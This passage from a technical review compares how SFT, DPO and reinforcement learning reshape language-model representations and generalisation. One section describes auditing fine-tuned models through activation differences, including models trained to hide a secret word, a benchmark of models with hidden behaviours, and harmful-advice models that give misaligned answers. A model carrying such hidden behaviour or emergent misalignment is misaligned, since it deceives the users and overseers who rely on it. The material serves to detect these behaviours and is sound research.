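Li and colleagues group SFT with DPO because effective rank rose during both. Effective rank does not depend on rotation, so both objectives can raise it while rotating particular subspaces by different amounts. The grouping is therefore reasonable for the number of directions in use, and the refusal experiment gives some support for grouping them by where changes occur within a prompt. It does not imply that SFT and DPO reorganise the model to the same degree. In the runs on Llama-3.1-8B, SFT rotated the behavioural subspaces about three times as far as DPO did, though how much of that comes from the objective is uncertain. The two results are not interchangeable, because the behavioural subspaces involve at most a few dozen directions, measured on texts chosen for one behaviour, while Li and colleagues measured the full set of final-layer representations,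 probably on web pages.

The high overlap of 0.939 was also measured for DPO without the usual SFT stage before it. When DPO followed SFT, the subspaces ended further from the base model than after SFT alone, so DPO does not reliably preserve the geometry in the pipeline developers normally use. To separate the effects, one could train one model with SFT and another with DPO from the same checkpoint until both change a behaviour equally, then measure effective rank and subspace overlap on the same texts.

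## Traces of the fine-tuning data in activations on unrelated text

Effective rank is unaffected by a shift that moves every hidden state by the same amount, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning moves a model's representations towards the training domain. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift directly in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran models on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it.

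### Turning a mean shift into words

Let $h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}$ be the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models at token $j$ of text $i$, in the middle layer. The average difference over $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big) = \mu^{\text{ft}}_j - \mu^{\text{base}}_j,$$

which is exactly the displacement of the mean at that position. Minder and colleagues used 10,000 texts and the first five tokens of each, with a separate average for each position.

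Averaging over so many texts isolates what the differences have in common. Suppose the difference on each text is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction each time. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the shared part still has length 1, while the other part shrinks to about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$.

They read the resulting vector in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, as if it were a final hidden state, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow ("man → man", for example) and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and record which tokens the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned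 model's hidden states at every token while it answers ordinary chat prompts. They call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

For Patchscope and steering, they first rescale the difference to the typical length of a hidden state, then use another language model to choose the strength. For Patchscope, it chooses the strength that gives the most coherent list of words, and for steering, the greatest strength that still gives coherent text. The results therefore reflect the direction of the shift but not its size, so a small shift could be as readable as a large one.

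### A model trained on false baking advice

In one experiment, the training data were 40,000 synthetic documents, each about 500 tokens long, that presented bad baking advice as professional practice. According to these documents, a cake should bake at 450°F, the butter should come straight from the freezer, and the batter needs a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

After this training, Minder and colleagues applied Patchscope to the average difference for Gemma 3 1B. The most likely token was "Culinary" (probability 0.52), and the list also included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a piece titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking".

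A second language model, acting as an investigator, used these results to describe the training as technical culinary instruction with scientific terminology. Its description scored 3 out of 5. The shift revealed the subject and style of the documents, but the description did not include most of the specific false claims.

### Thirty-three models and an automated investigator

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

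| Training data | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents that assert false facts | 20 |
| Harmful advice on medicine, sport or finance | 6 |
| Guessing games in which the model hides a word and gives hints | 6 |
| Number sequences that give the model a preference for cats | 1 |

At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and type of data. The average hidden state of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. The result also held when three different language models judged relevance, although they disagreed about many individual tokens.

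The cat model's training data contained only numbers, but its Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The investigator identified the model's preference for cats without asking it any questions. In this case the shift reflected what the model had learned rather than the words in its training data.

To test how useful the traces were, Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the word lists and samples of steered text and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A comparison agent received ordinary answers to the same prompts and could ask up to 50 questions. To score 2, an agent had to identify roughly the right subject, and to score 4 or more, it had to give specific details.

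| Investigator | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage in finding the broad subject is large and does not depend on clever questioning. The paper's claim of a more than thirtyfold advantage on specific details is less stable, because the denominator of that ratio is a success rate of about 1 per cent. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5 as the investigator, the corresponding success rates were 60 and 6 per cent, a tenfold advantage.

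Most of the 33 models were trained with LoRA, but LoRA does not explain the traces. When Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three sets of false facts with full fine-tuning, the traces became slightly stronger. The traces also extended beyond the first five tokens. They generally weakened at later positions, but some information remained in the first 128 tokens.

The effects of the narrow training could even outweigh those of an earlier, much broader stage. For two of the original models, Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained model, before any chat training, with the chat model after it had learned the false facts, so the difference included the effects of both stages. The trace of the false facts was weaker in this comparison, but the investigator scored about as well.

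### Removing the shift

A readable trace could be harmless. To test whether it affected predictions, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's component on the same token:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

If $\bar\delta$ lies along the first of two coordinates, and the original and fine-tuned hidden states are $(1,4)$ and $(3,5)$, the new state is $(1,5)$. The fine-tuned model then completes its prediction from this state. Removing the shift should raise the loss on texts where the shift helps and lower it on texts where the shift does harm.

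The experiment used three models, with results averaged over three sets of false facts. The paper plots the effects at several positions and describes their signs, but doesn't state their average sizes.

| Model | Loss on fine-tuning documents | Loss on unrelated web text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | rises | falls |
| Llama 3.2 1B | rises | falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | rises | rises slightly, about as much as in the control |

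For Qwen and Llama, the same change to the hidden states improved performance on the fine-tuning documents and worsened it on other text. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the correlation between effective rank and performance that Li and colleagues reported, because it comes from an intervention on the representation itself. The Gemma result is ambiguous because the model's hidden states had moved so far during fine-tuning that replacing their component along almost any direction disrupted the model.

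The control used 64 other directions, each the difference between two of the original model's hidden states at random tokens. For Qwen and Llama, replacing the components along these directions had almost no effect, so the act of replacement alone does not explain the result. But the control replacements probably changed the hidden states much less than the replacement along $\bar\delta$ did. A replacement changes a hidden state only as much as the two models differ along the chosen direction. They differ along $\bar\delta$ by construction, whereas the control directions were chosen without reference to fine-tuning.

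A stricter control would use other directions in which fine-tuning changed the activations just as much. Restoring part of the original model's state should often make a fine-tuned model behave more like the original, so that it predicts web text better and the fine-tuning documents worse. Without the stricter control, we know that the mean shift contributes to this trade-off, but not whether it contributes more than other changes of the same size.

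The intervention also removes more than a constant shift. Suppose the average displacement along the first coordinate in the example above is 1.5. Subtracting that average would give $(1.5, 5)$, but the replacement gives $(1, 5)$, so it also removes the change specific to that token. Some of the effect could therefore come from changes along the same direction that depend on the text.

The test provides limited evidence about generalisation for two reasons. Minder and colleagues measured the benefit on the fine-tuning documents themselves, not on held-out documents from the same source. The harm they measured was a higher loss on ordinary web text, which is closer to forgetting than to failing to apply a new skill to a new topic. They do not say how much of the total increase in that loss the shift accounts for.

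### Mixing unrelated text into the training data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting to data that share one subject. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always representing "this is about cake", whatever the input.

A simple calculation shows why unrelated data should help. Suppose a constant shift lowers the loss by $g$ on each fine-tuning document and raises it by $k$ on each unrelated one. With $r$ unrelated documents for every fine-tuning document, its net benefit is $g - rk$. A shift that appears only on relevant text has a benefit of $g$ whatever the mixture. When $r = 0$ the two do equally well, so the training data give the model no reason to prefer the second. Any unrelated data break the tie. (The cat model fits this account less easily, since its number sequences have no obvious subject in common with cats.)

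To test the idea, they kept the 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 documents from C4, a collection of web pages. Adding even 4,000 substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning text, no investigator averaged a score above 2. With twice as much web text, steering had little more effect than the baseline in all three models, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

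Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model judged whether the true or the false account was more likely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with only 4,000 extra documents, but the score for believing the false facts fell too. That score fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened both the trace and the learning.

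They then repeated the ablation on the models trained with twice as much web text. Removing the shift still raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, but only about half as much as before, and it now raised the loss slightly on web text as well. Removing the direction no longer helped one kind of text at the expense of the other, perhaps because the mixed training had made it useful for both. These models had also trained for three times as many steps and so were probably further from the original, which could make any replacement more disruptive. That would explain the small rise on web text, but it should also have made the effect on the fine-tuning documents larger, so the fact that this effect shrank is more convincing.

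Unwanted behaviour can persist even when the trace weakens. In another experiment, Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into training on harmful advice. This weakened the traces, but the models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the subject of the advice affected this behaviour far more than the mixing did. The spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others therefore does not depend entirely on a strong, readable mean shift.

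Blocking the shift during training worked less well than changing the data. Removing the component along the five average differences from the middle layer at every training step still left substantial traces in all three models. The models may have encoded the same information along other directions.

### Later readings of narrow models

Some later work supports the basic finding for narrow training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reimplemented the method on a Qwen3.5 model and found that it works where training leaves a trace on ordinary text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a different technique that translates activations into sentences, and recovered the secret word from most of the guessing-game models it tested.

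The choice of models may still make the phenomenon look more general than it is. Twenty of the 33 models were trained on synthetic documents, and *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, suggests that some models trained this way are particularly easy to examine with interpretability tools. This training also differs from the usual SFT because the model learns to predict whole documents rather than responses to prompts.

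### Broad chat training and DPO

Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found no clear signal above the baselines and do not claim that ordinary chat training leaves the same traces. The one exception was a position in Qwen where seven Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition", counted as relevant. The developers' training data were not available, so the researchers used a public instruction data set instead and could not tell whether these phrases were common in the real data.

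Models adapted to a moderately broad domain gave intermediate results. Three vision-language models, trained on questions about biomedical, food or satellite images, had almost no relevant tokens but showed a small steering effect. Their training examples were less similar to one another than the narrow models' examples were, which fits the overfitting explanation.

These weak results do not rule out a mean shift in chat models. The method detects a shift through the words it brings up, and broad training may move the mean in a direction that no short list of words describes. For example, no single word obviously marks a change towards polite, well-organised answers the way "Culinary" marks a change towards cooking. Measuring the length of $\bar\delta$ relative to the spread of the hidden states would test for a shift whether or not words can describe it.

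Researchers comparing pretrained and chat models can also mistake the effects of formatting for those of training. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined studies that give the chat model its chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) but give the pretrained model plain text. Without a control for the template, the effective rank of the differences between the models' activations was inflated 2.0- to 3.9-fold in three model families. Minder and colleagues' measurements on web text should largely avoid this problem, because both models process the same text.

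The evidence for DPO is indirect. None of the 33 models was trained narrowly with DPO, and the chat models' training recipes are not fully known. *ECHO* found a shared offset after preference optimisation, which shows that such training can shift the mean activation, but not that the shift reveals what the preference data was about.

*MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering method, approximates the effect of DPO as adding one fixed vector to every hidden state. The paper notes that the loss does not imply a common direction when the competing tokens vary between preference pairs. A readable shift therefore seems more likely when the preferences all concern one subject or style than when they cover many.

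*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated SFT and DPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B by measuring changes in a graph of which sparse features are active together. The distance between two SFT runs with the same recipe was more than half the distance from either run to the original model, so much of the apparent change could vary from run to run. But after 29 steps, the distances moved by four SFT runs did not overlap with those of four DPO runs, and the gap was at least five times the spread within either group. This is good evidence that the two methods changed the model by different amounts under those settings. However, the graph does not record a mean shift, so this comparison does not test whether DPO leaves traces like those of the cake-baking model.

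## Controlled comparisons of gains on the training distribution and losses elsewhere

Minder and colleagues measured a higher loss on web text, but that doesn't show how much worse a model's answers become, or whether another kind of training would have done the same damage. To find out, several groups have each trained one base model in different ways and tested every version outside its training data. The SFT version usually performs worst, but the versions nearly always differ in more than their loss function.

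### One set of mathematics problems, two kinds of training

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For RLVR, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for a correct final answer. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before answering or answer directly, so the researchers trained one SFT model on each kind of solution.

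The evaluation covers twelve benchmarks in three groups of four. The first group contains new mathematics problems. The second contains other reasoning tasks (programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical examinations). The third changes both the task and the expected form of the answer. The models must answer questions about a passage (CoQA), judge how long or how often things happen (MC-TACO), follow explicit instructions (IFEval) and spot made-up statements (HaluEval).

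| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT on direct answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RLVR | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These are averages of the individual benchmark scores. (The paper gives 60.0 as the RLVR model's average on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both SFT models improved on other reasoning, but almost all of that gain came from the planning test, where the base model scored 10.7 per cent and every trained model scored between 65 and 70. The test is multiple-choice, and guessing among nine options would score higher than 10.7 per cent, so the base model probably failed to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, the base model averaged 36.6, compared with 37.5 after SFT on long reasoning and 46.2 after RLVR.

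The fall on general tasks also seems partly due to answer format. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a statement is factual, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score about 50 per cent by guessing. The two SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3 per cent, so they must usually have answered in a form that the grader did not accept.

Huan and colleagues give an example of what may have gone wrong. They asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that the trained models wrote. In the RLVR model's answer, 14 tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 in the SFT model's answer, though a longer answer has more tokens that could change rank. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had carried over reasoning aloud to a task that did not call for it, which a user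 would still count as a failure, but a different one from losing knowledge.

To compare models that had gained different amounts in mathematics, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. It divides the average relative gain on one group of benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\bar g_{\text{general}}}{\bar g_{\text{maths}}}, \qquad g_b = \frac{s'_b}{s_b} - 1.$$

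Here $s_b$ and $s'_b$ are the scores on benchmark $b$ before and after training, and a bar marks the average over a group of benchmarks. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. SFT on direct answers has an index of −250 and SFT on long reasoning has one of −41, yet the model trained on direct answers lost less on general tasks (an average of 45 per cent, compared with 65 per cent). Its index is worse because it gained only 18 per cent in mathematics, while the model trained on long reasoning gained 157 per cent.

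The same index showed a similar pattern in publicly released reasoning models. All nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index for general tasks, while five of six RLVR models had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, and all six RLVR models began as base models. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer in the expected form and can lose that skill, whereas a base model has more to gain from almost any training that makes its answers more orderly. The controlled experiment avoids this confound because all its models share one starting point.

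### What the PCA shift measures

Huan and colleagues also measured how far the hidden states moved. For each layer $i$, let $U_i$ hold the two leading principal directions and let $\mu_i$ be the average hidden state over a benchmark's questions. Their PCA shift is then

$$d = \bigg\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} U_i^\top\big(\mu_i^{\text{tuned}} - \mu_i^{\text{base}}\big)\bigg\rVert,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. This form assumes that both models' vectors are projected onto the same axes. If each cloud had its own axes and were centred on its own mean, the average projection would be zero for both models.

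The PCA shift measures the shift of the mean along two directions per layer, not a change in spread. Shifts in different layers can also cancel. If the mean moves by 30 along the first direction in half of the layers and by −30 in the other half, then $d = 0$.

| Model | Shift on mathematics | Shift on general tasks | Score on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
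| SFT on direct answers | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| RLVR | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

RLVR produced the smallest shift on every group of tasks, and Huan and colleagues conclude that it preserves the model's features better. On general tasks, though, the size of the shift doesn't explain the scores. The RLVR model and the model trained on long reasoning shifted by almost the same amount, but their scores differed by 32 points. The model trained on direct answers shifted three times as far as the long-reasoning model but scored 8 points higher.

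Results from two more models built on Qwen3-14B-Base also suggest that a large shift in the mean can accompany good performance. The developers' own Qwen3-14B had the largest shift on general tasks, 129.8, although Huan and colleagues expected it to be the best all-round model of this size. General-Reasoner, trained by reinforcement learning on broader data, shifted by 64.8 and still had a positive transferability index. This may be because learning to be a useful assistant also moves the mean.

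### Rules and pictures that change after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the test in a more controlled way, altering one feature of a task at a time. They used two tasks and one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both images and text.

In the first, a card game, the model has to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a jack, a ten, a three and an ace give $10 + 10 + 3 + 1 = 24$ under the training rule. The same sum comes to 25 under the test rule, and a correct answer is $(11 + 10 + 3) \times 1$.

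The second task is navigation through real streets. The model learned to give compass directions such as "north", and the test required relative ones such as "left". Both tests change a rule within a familiar task, and the navigation test also changes the vocabulary of the answer. For the versions with images, Chu and colleagues also tested a change in appearance alone. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in other cities.

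Chu and colleagues began every run with a short SFT stage, then continued from that shared checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Change in the test | Task | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule | Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
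| Rule | Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Rule | Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Appearance | Cards, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Appearance | Navigation, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for navigation under a changed rule are the share of individual steps that were right, and the others are the share of whole tasks completed. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is too steep to be only a loss of navigation skill, since guessing between left and right would score higher. The model probably kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt said, because every example in its SFT data had used them.

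The last row is weaker evidence of a loss under SFT than its percentages suggest. They equal 3, 2 and 14 out of 18, so if the test has 18 routes, the loss is a single route. The gain under reinforcement learning is much too large to dismiss in that way.

The paper's title needs qualifying, because some of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT comes from practice at correcting mistakes. In both training and testing, the model could revise its answer after a checking program commented on it, which is help that SFT did not obviously have. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new card rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with one round and the same amount of computation.

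The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first SFT stage, all their reinforcement-learning runs on the card game failed, because the base model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. When they started from a checkpoint where SFT had continued for too long, reinforcement learning could not restore the performance lost under the new rule.

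In the card game with images, SFT did not do well even on the training rule. Ten further runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model unfrozen did not fix this, and more SFT made the model worse at reading the cards. Chu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text dominated the loss because it has many more tokens than the list of cards. SFT failed on both familiar and unfamiliar data here, so we should not count this case as a trade-off between them.

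### DPO under a changed answer format

The results above don't concern DPO, but *Metis-SPECS* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025; not the team that compared graphs of sparse features) compared it directly with SFT in vision-language models. SFT used the preferred response from each DPO pair, so both methods had the same prompts and good answers. The in-distribution test required the answer format used in training, and the out-of-distribution test required a different format for similar reasoning tasks.

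SFT improved fastest on the trained format but did poorly on the new one. DPO improved more slowly at first but did better on the new format, and the gap grew with training. A third method, which added the SFT loss to the DPO loss, had the best overall score, so it is hard to attribute SFT's poor performance on the new format to the SFT loss alone.

Chen and colleagues combine the two tests in a "generalisation factor". If $G_{\text{ID}}$ and $G_{\text{OOD}}$ are the gains over the untrained model, then

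$$\Gamma = \frac{5\,G_{\text{ID}}\,G_{\text{OOD}}}{4\,G_{\text{ID}} + G_{\text{OOD}}}.$$

The formula scores balanced gains higher: gains of 0.2 on both tests give 0.20, while gains of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.12. But it becomes misleading when performance on the new format falls. A gain of 0.02 on the trained format and a loss of 0.1 on the new one give $\Gamma = 0.5$, higher than the score for either pair of gains, so the separate curves are safer evidence than the combined score.

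DPO started more slowly, so the model may have lost less outside the training distribution simply because it had changed less. DPO's small rotation of behavioural subspaces raised the same doubt.

The refusal experiment of Yunis and colleagues partly answers the doubt, because models trained with either method learned the trained refusals about equally well, yet the DPO models refused more of the new kinds of irrelevant request. The new requests differed from the training requests in topic and task rather than format. Success also meant applying the new behaviour more widely, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether DPO preserves old abilities.

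*Metis-SPECS* mainly reports the gain from a complete pipeline, in which a DPO stage teaches the answer format before RLVR begins. The finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.2 on MEGA-Bench, a broad test of tasks with images, against 35.1 for the model it started from. But a version labelled "zero", apparently trained by reinforcement learning without the DPO stage, scored 38.0. If so, DPO contributed at most about 1.2 of the 4.1 points gained.

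Wang and colleagues' study of negative learning suggests how DPO might generalise. DPO's push down on rejected responses moved the model towards its final answers late in training, and only on prompts from another data set. Wang and colleagues then removed each push at the stage when it opposed the final answers, which was early for the push down and later for the push up on preferred responses. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. So each push was useful even when it opposed the final answers, perhaps because it restrained the other.

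They also tried gradually shifting the weight during training from raising the probability of preferred responses to lowering the probability of rejected ones. This improved the win rate over ordinary DPO in each model they tested, averaged over three runs. These experiments support the idea that the rejected responses contribute something, but they compare only versions of DPO, so they do not test whether SFT on the same preferred responses would have generalised less well.

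### Stronger DPO pressure and the loss of steerability

A model can also fail out of distribution by no longer responding to an instruction absent from its training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied this with questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Their questions cover six cultural values, each with two opposing sides. For each value, they trained one model towards each side (twelve runs per setting), and they held out all questions about work and family along with a third of the rest.

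For each held-out question, they then tested which side the model chooses by default, whether it complies when the prompt describes one side as a principle and tells it to follow that principle, and whether it can tell which answer fits a described principle. They called a question steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions, so a model that always takes the same side scores zero.

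The table below gives Llama 3.1's averages over the twelve runs. The last column is for the finished SFT models after Dierking and colleagues trained them further, only on questions about which answer matches a described principle.

| Share of held-out questions | Base model | After one-sided SFT | After further SFT on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
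| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

SFT moved the default as intended but removed almost all of the base model's ability to respond to instructions. The result was the same for work and family, which the training did not cover, so the new default generalised very well to new topics.

The damage was smaller when the model answered in its own words. Compliance with instructions to take the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means that the answer ignores the instruction and 7 means full compliance. Many of these models picked the trained option in multiple-choice questions whichever side the instruction requested, but still leaned towards the requested side in prose. The training had used only multiple-choice questions, so the loss was greatest in that format.

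The DPO experiments used GPT-4.1 mini without a preceding SFT stage. Dierking and colleagues report $\beta$ as an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in the DPO loss given at the start, so larger values in their notation let the model move further from the reference model. In the notation of that loss, steerability stayed above 80 per cent at $\beta = 2$ and fell below 25 per cent at $\beta = 0.05$.

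The weighting in the DPO gradient helps to explain the difference. A pair's weight is $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as the margin $m$ rises from 0 to 2. To reach a margin of 2, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 1 when $\beta = 2$, but by 40 when $\beta = 0.05$. With the smaller $\beta$, training can therefore keep separating the two responses long after the model has learned to prefer the right one.

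Unlike in most of the other comparisons, the runs with high and low steerability had learned the target behaviour about equally well, since the default had moved almost completely to the trained side at every value of $\beta$. The loss of steerability therefore came from pressure beyond what was needed to move the default. Whether DPO preserves the model thus depends on $\beta$, which developers choose, and the common value of 0.1 lies inside the range where steerability fell.

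The result is limited because each configuration had a single run and the training data were deliberately one-sided. The measure also uses the probabilities of the letters A and B, and in three of the Llama SFT runs the model gave those letters almost no probability. In the six runs where the letters kept at least 80 per cent of the probability, steerability was still no higher than 0.9 per cent, so the loss of probability on the letters does not explain the SFT result. Dierking and colleagues did not measure hidden states, so their findings do not show whether a spread, a mean shift or a rotation accompanied the loss of steerability.

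### SFT that generalises

The last column of the table above is evidence that SFT can generalise. The further training consisted only of questions about which answer matched a principle, with no instruction to follow one. Steerability still rose from 0.9 to 95 per cent on held-out questions, with 94 and 93 per cent in the two domains that no training had covered. In free answers, obedience to both sides ended at 6.63, slightly above the base model's 6.28, though one run produced few valid answers.

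The loss function was the same in both stages. The difference lay in the data. In the first stage, one side was always right, and the model could lower its loss without reading anything about principles. In the second stage the right answer depended on the principle described, and each question appeared with both. (The wording of the two kinds of prompt was similar, so part of the recovery may be transfer between near-identical tasks.)

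The quick recovery also suggests that the one-sided training had made the model stop using the ability, rather than erasing it. We can't tell which of these has happened from a poor score after SFT alone, but a short round of further training is one way to find out.

Chu and colleagues cite FLAN, an earlier project in which SFT on many kinds of instruction improved performance on tasks outside the training set, but their own SFT data contained only one rule per task. A natural follow-up would be to vary the card values or direction words during SFT and then test on a rule held back from training. However, the constant rule cannot fully explain their result, because reinforcement learning also used only one rule per task and did not fail in the same way.

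Data selection may also help. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) examines the generalisation gap in vision-language models in terms of training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it. It also cites earlier evidence that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can improve reasoning in fairly small models more than reinforcement learning does, though it accepts that SFT still tends to generalise less.

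Huan and colleagues directly tested how much the responses matter. They trained two SFT models on the same problems, with the same loss function and the same teacher, but the teacher reasoned at length for one and answered directly for the other. On MC-TACO, the model trained on long reasoning fell from 67.7 to 38.2 per cent, while the one trained on direct answers scored 66.1. Changing the style of the solutions removed nearly all of the drop on that test, but also most of the gain in mathematics.

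### Differences besides the loss function

Huan and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RLVR. SFT ran for 1.5 passes through the data in batches of 512, which is about 138 updates. RLVR ran for 140 steps, each divided into smaller batches, for perhaps 560 updates in all. Adding up the learning rate over the updates gives 0.0069 for SFT and 0.00056 for RLVR. With an optimiser such as Adam, where step size depends mainly on the learning rate, the SFT model's weights could move about twelve times as far as the RLVR model's. The same doubt applies to the crosscoder results of Shi and colleagues, whose runs used the same two learning rates.

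The source of the responses matters even if the learning rates match. For a single token, the SFT gradient pushes up the target's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. A teacher with an unfamiliar style supplies many low-probability tokens, including tokens that have nothing to do with solving the problem. Training on the model's own correct answers with the ordinary SFT loss would reduce these pushes without reinforcement learning.

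RLVR also slows down by itself in a way that SFT does not. Huan and colleagues' method compares the 16 attempts at each problem with one another, so a problem contributes nothing to the update when all the attempts succeed or all fail. SFT keeps raising the probability of every target token until it reaches 1. After the same number of steps, an RLVR run and an SFT run can therefore be at very different points relative to what the task required.

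Giving both methods equal computation does not solve this. In the experiments of Chu and colleagues, reinforcement learning had to use part of its computation to generate answers, which leaves SFT with more updates for the same total. Dierking and colleagues show how much the stopping point can matter. In Llama 3.1, SFT had moved the default almost completely within a small part of the first pass through the data. Steerability still fell from 27 per cent after 48 updates to 0.7 per cent after 1,314, although most of those later updates hardly changed the behaviour being trained.

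The same paper has the most closely matched comparison of SFT with a reward-based method. Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a learned reward model and the same questions, learning rate, batch size and number of passes as for SFT. Averaged over both directions of steering, obedience in free answers fell from 6.28 to 5.85 after SFT. It fell further at every setting of the reward-based training, to between 4.3 and 5.5 depending on $\beta$. Some of the lowest scores came from the weakest reward pressure, contrary to the pattern for DPO.

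This version of reinforcement learning computed the expected reward exactly over two fixed answers to each question, without sampling any text. In the experiments of Huan and Chu, the model learned from answers it had written itself. Since a reward in the objective was not enough to protect the model here, the advantage in the other two experiments plausibly came from training on the model's own responses, together with smaller updates.

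## Experiments that vary the length of pretraining

The result of fine-tuning also depends on the model it starts from. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same data. In one small model, longer pretraining kept improving the base model but eventually made the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which is the main evidence for their claim that SFT harms performance out of distribution.

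### Fine-tuning successive checkpoints

Springer and colleagues used six public checkpoints from each of three models. By a common rule, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, but developers often train on far more to get a better small model.

| Model | Pretraining tokens, first to last checkpoint | Tokens per parameter at the last checkpoint |
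|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04 to 3.1 trillion | about 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08 to 3.9 trillion | about 560 |
| LLM360-Amber, 7 billion parameters | 0.12 to 1.3 trillion | about 190 |

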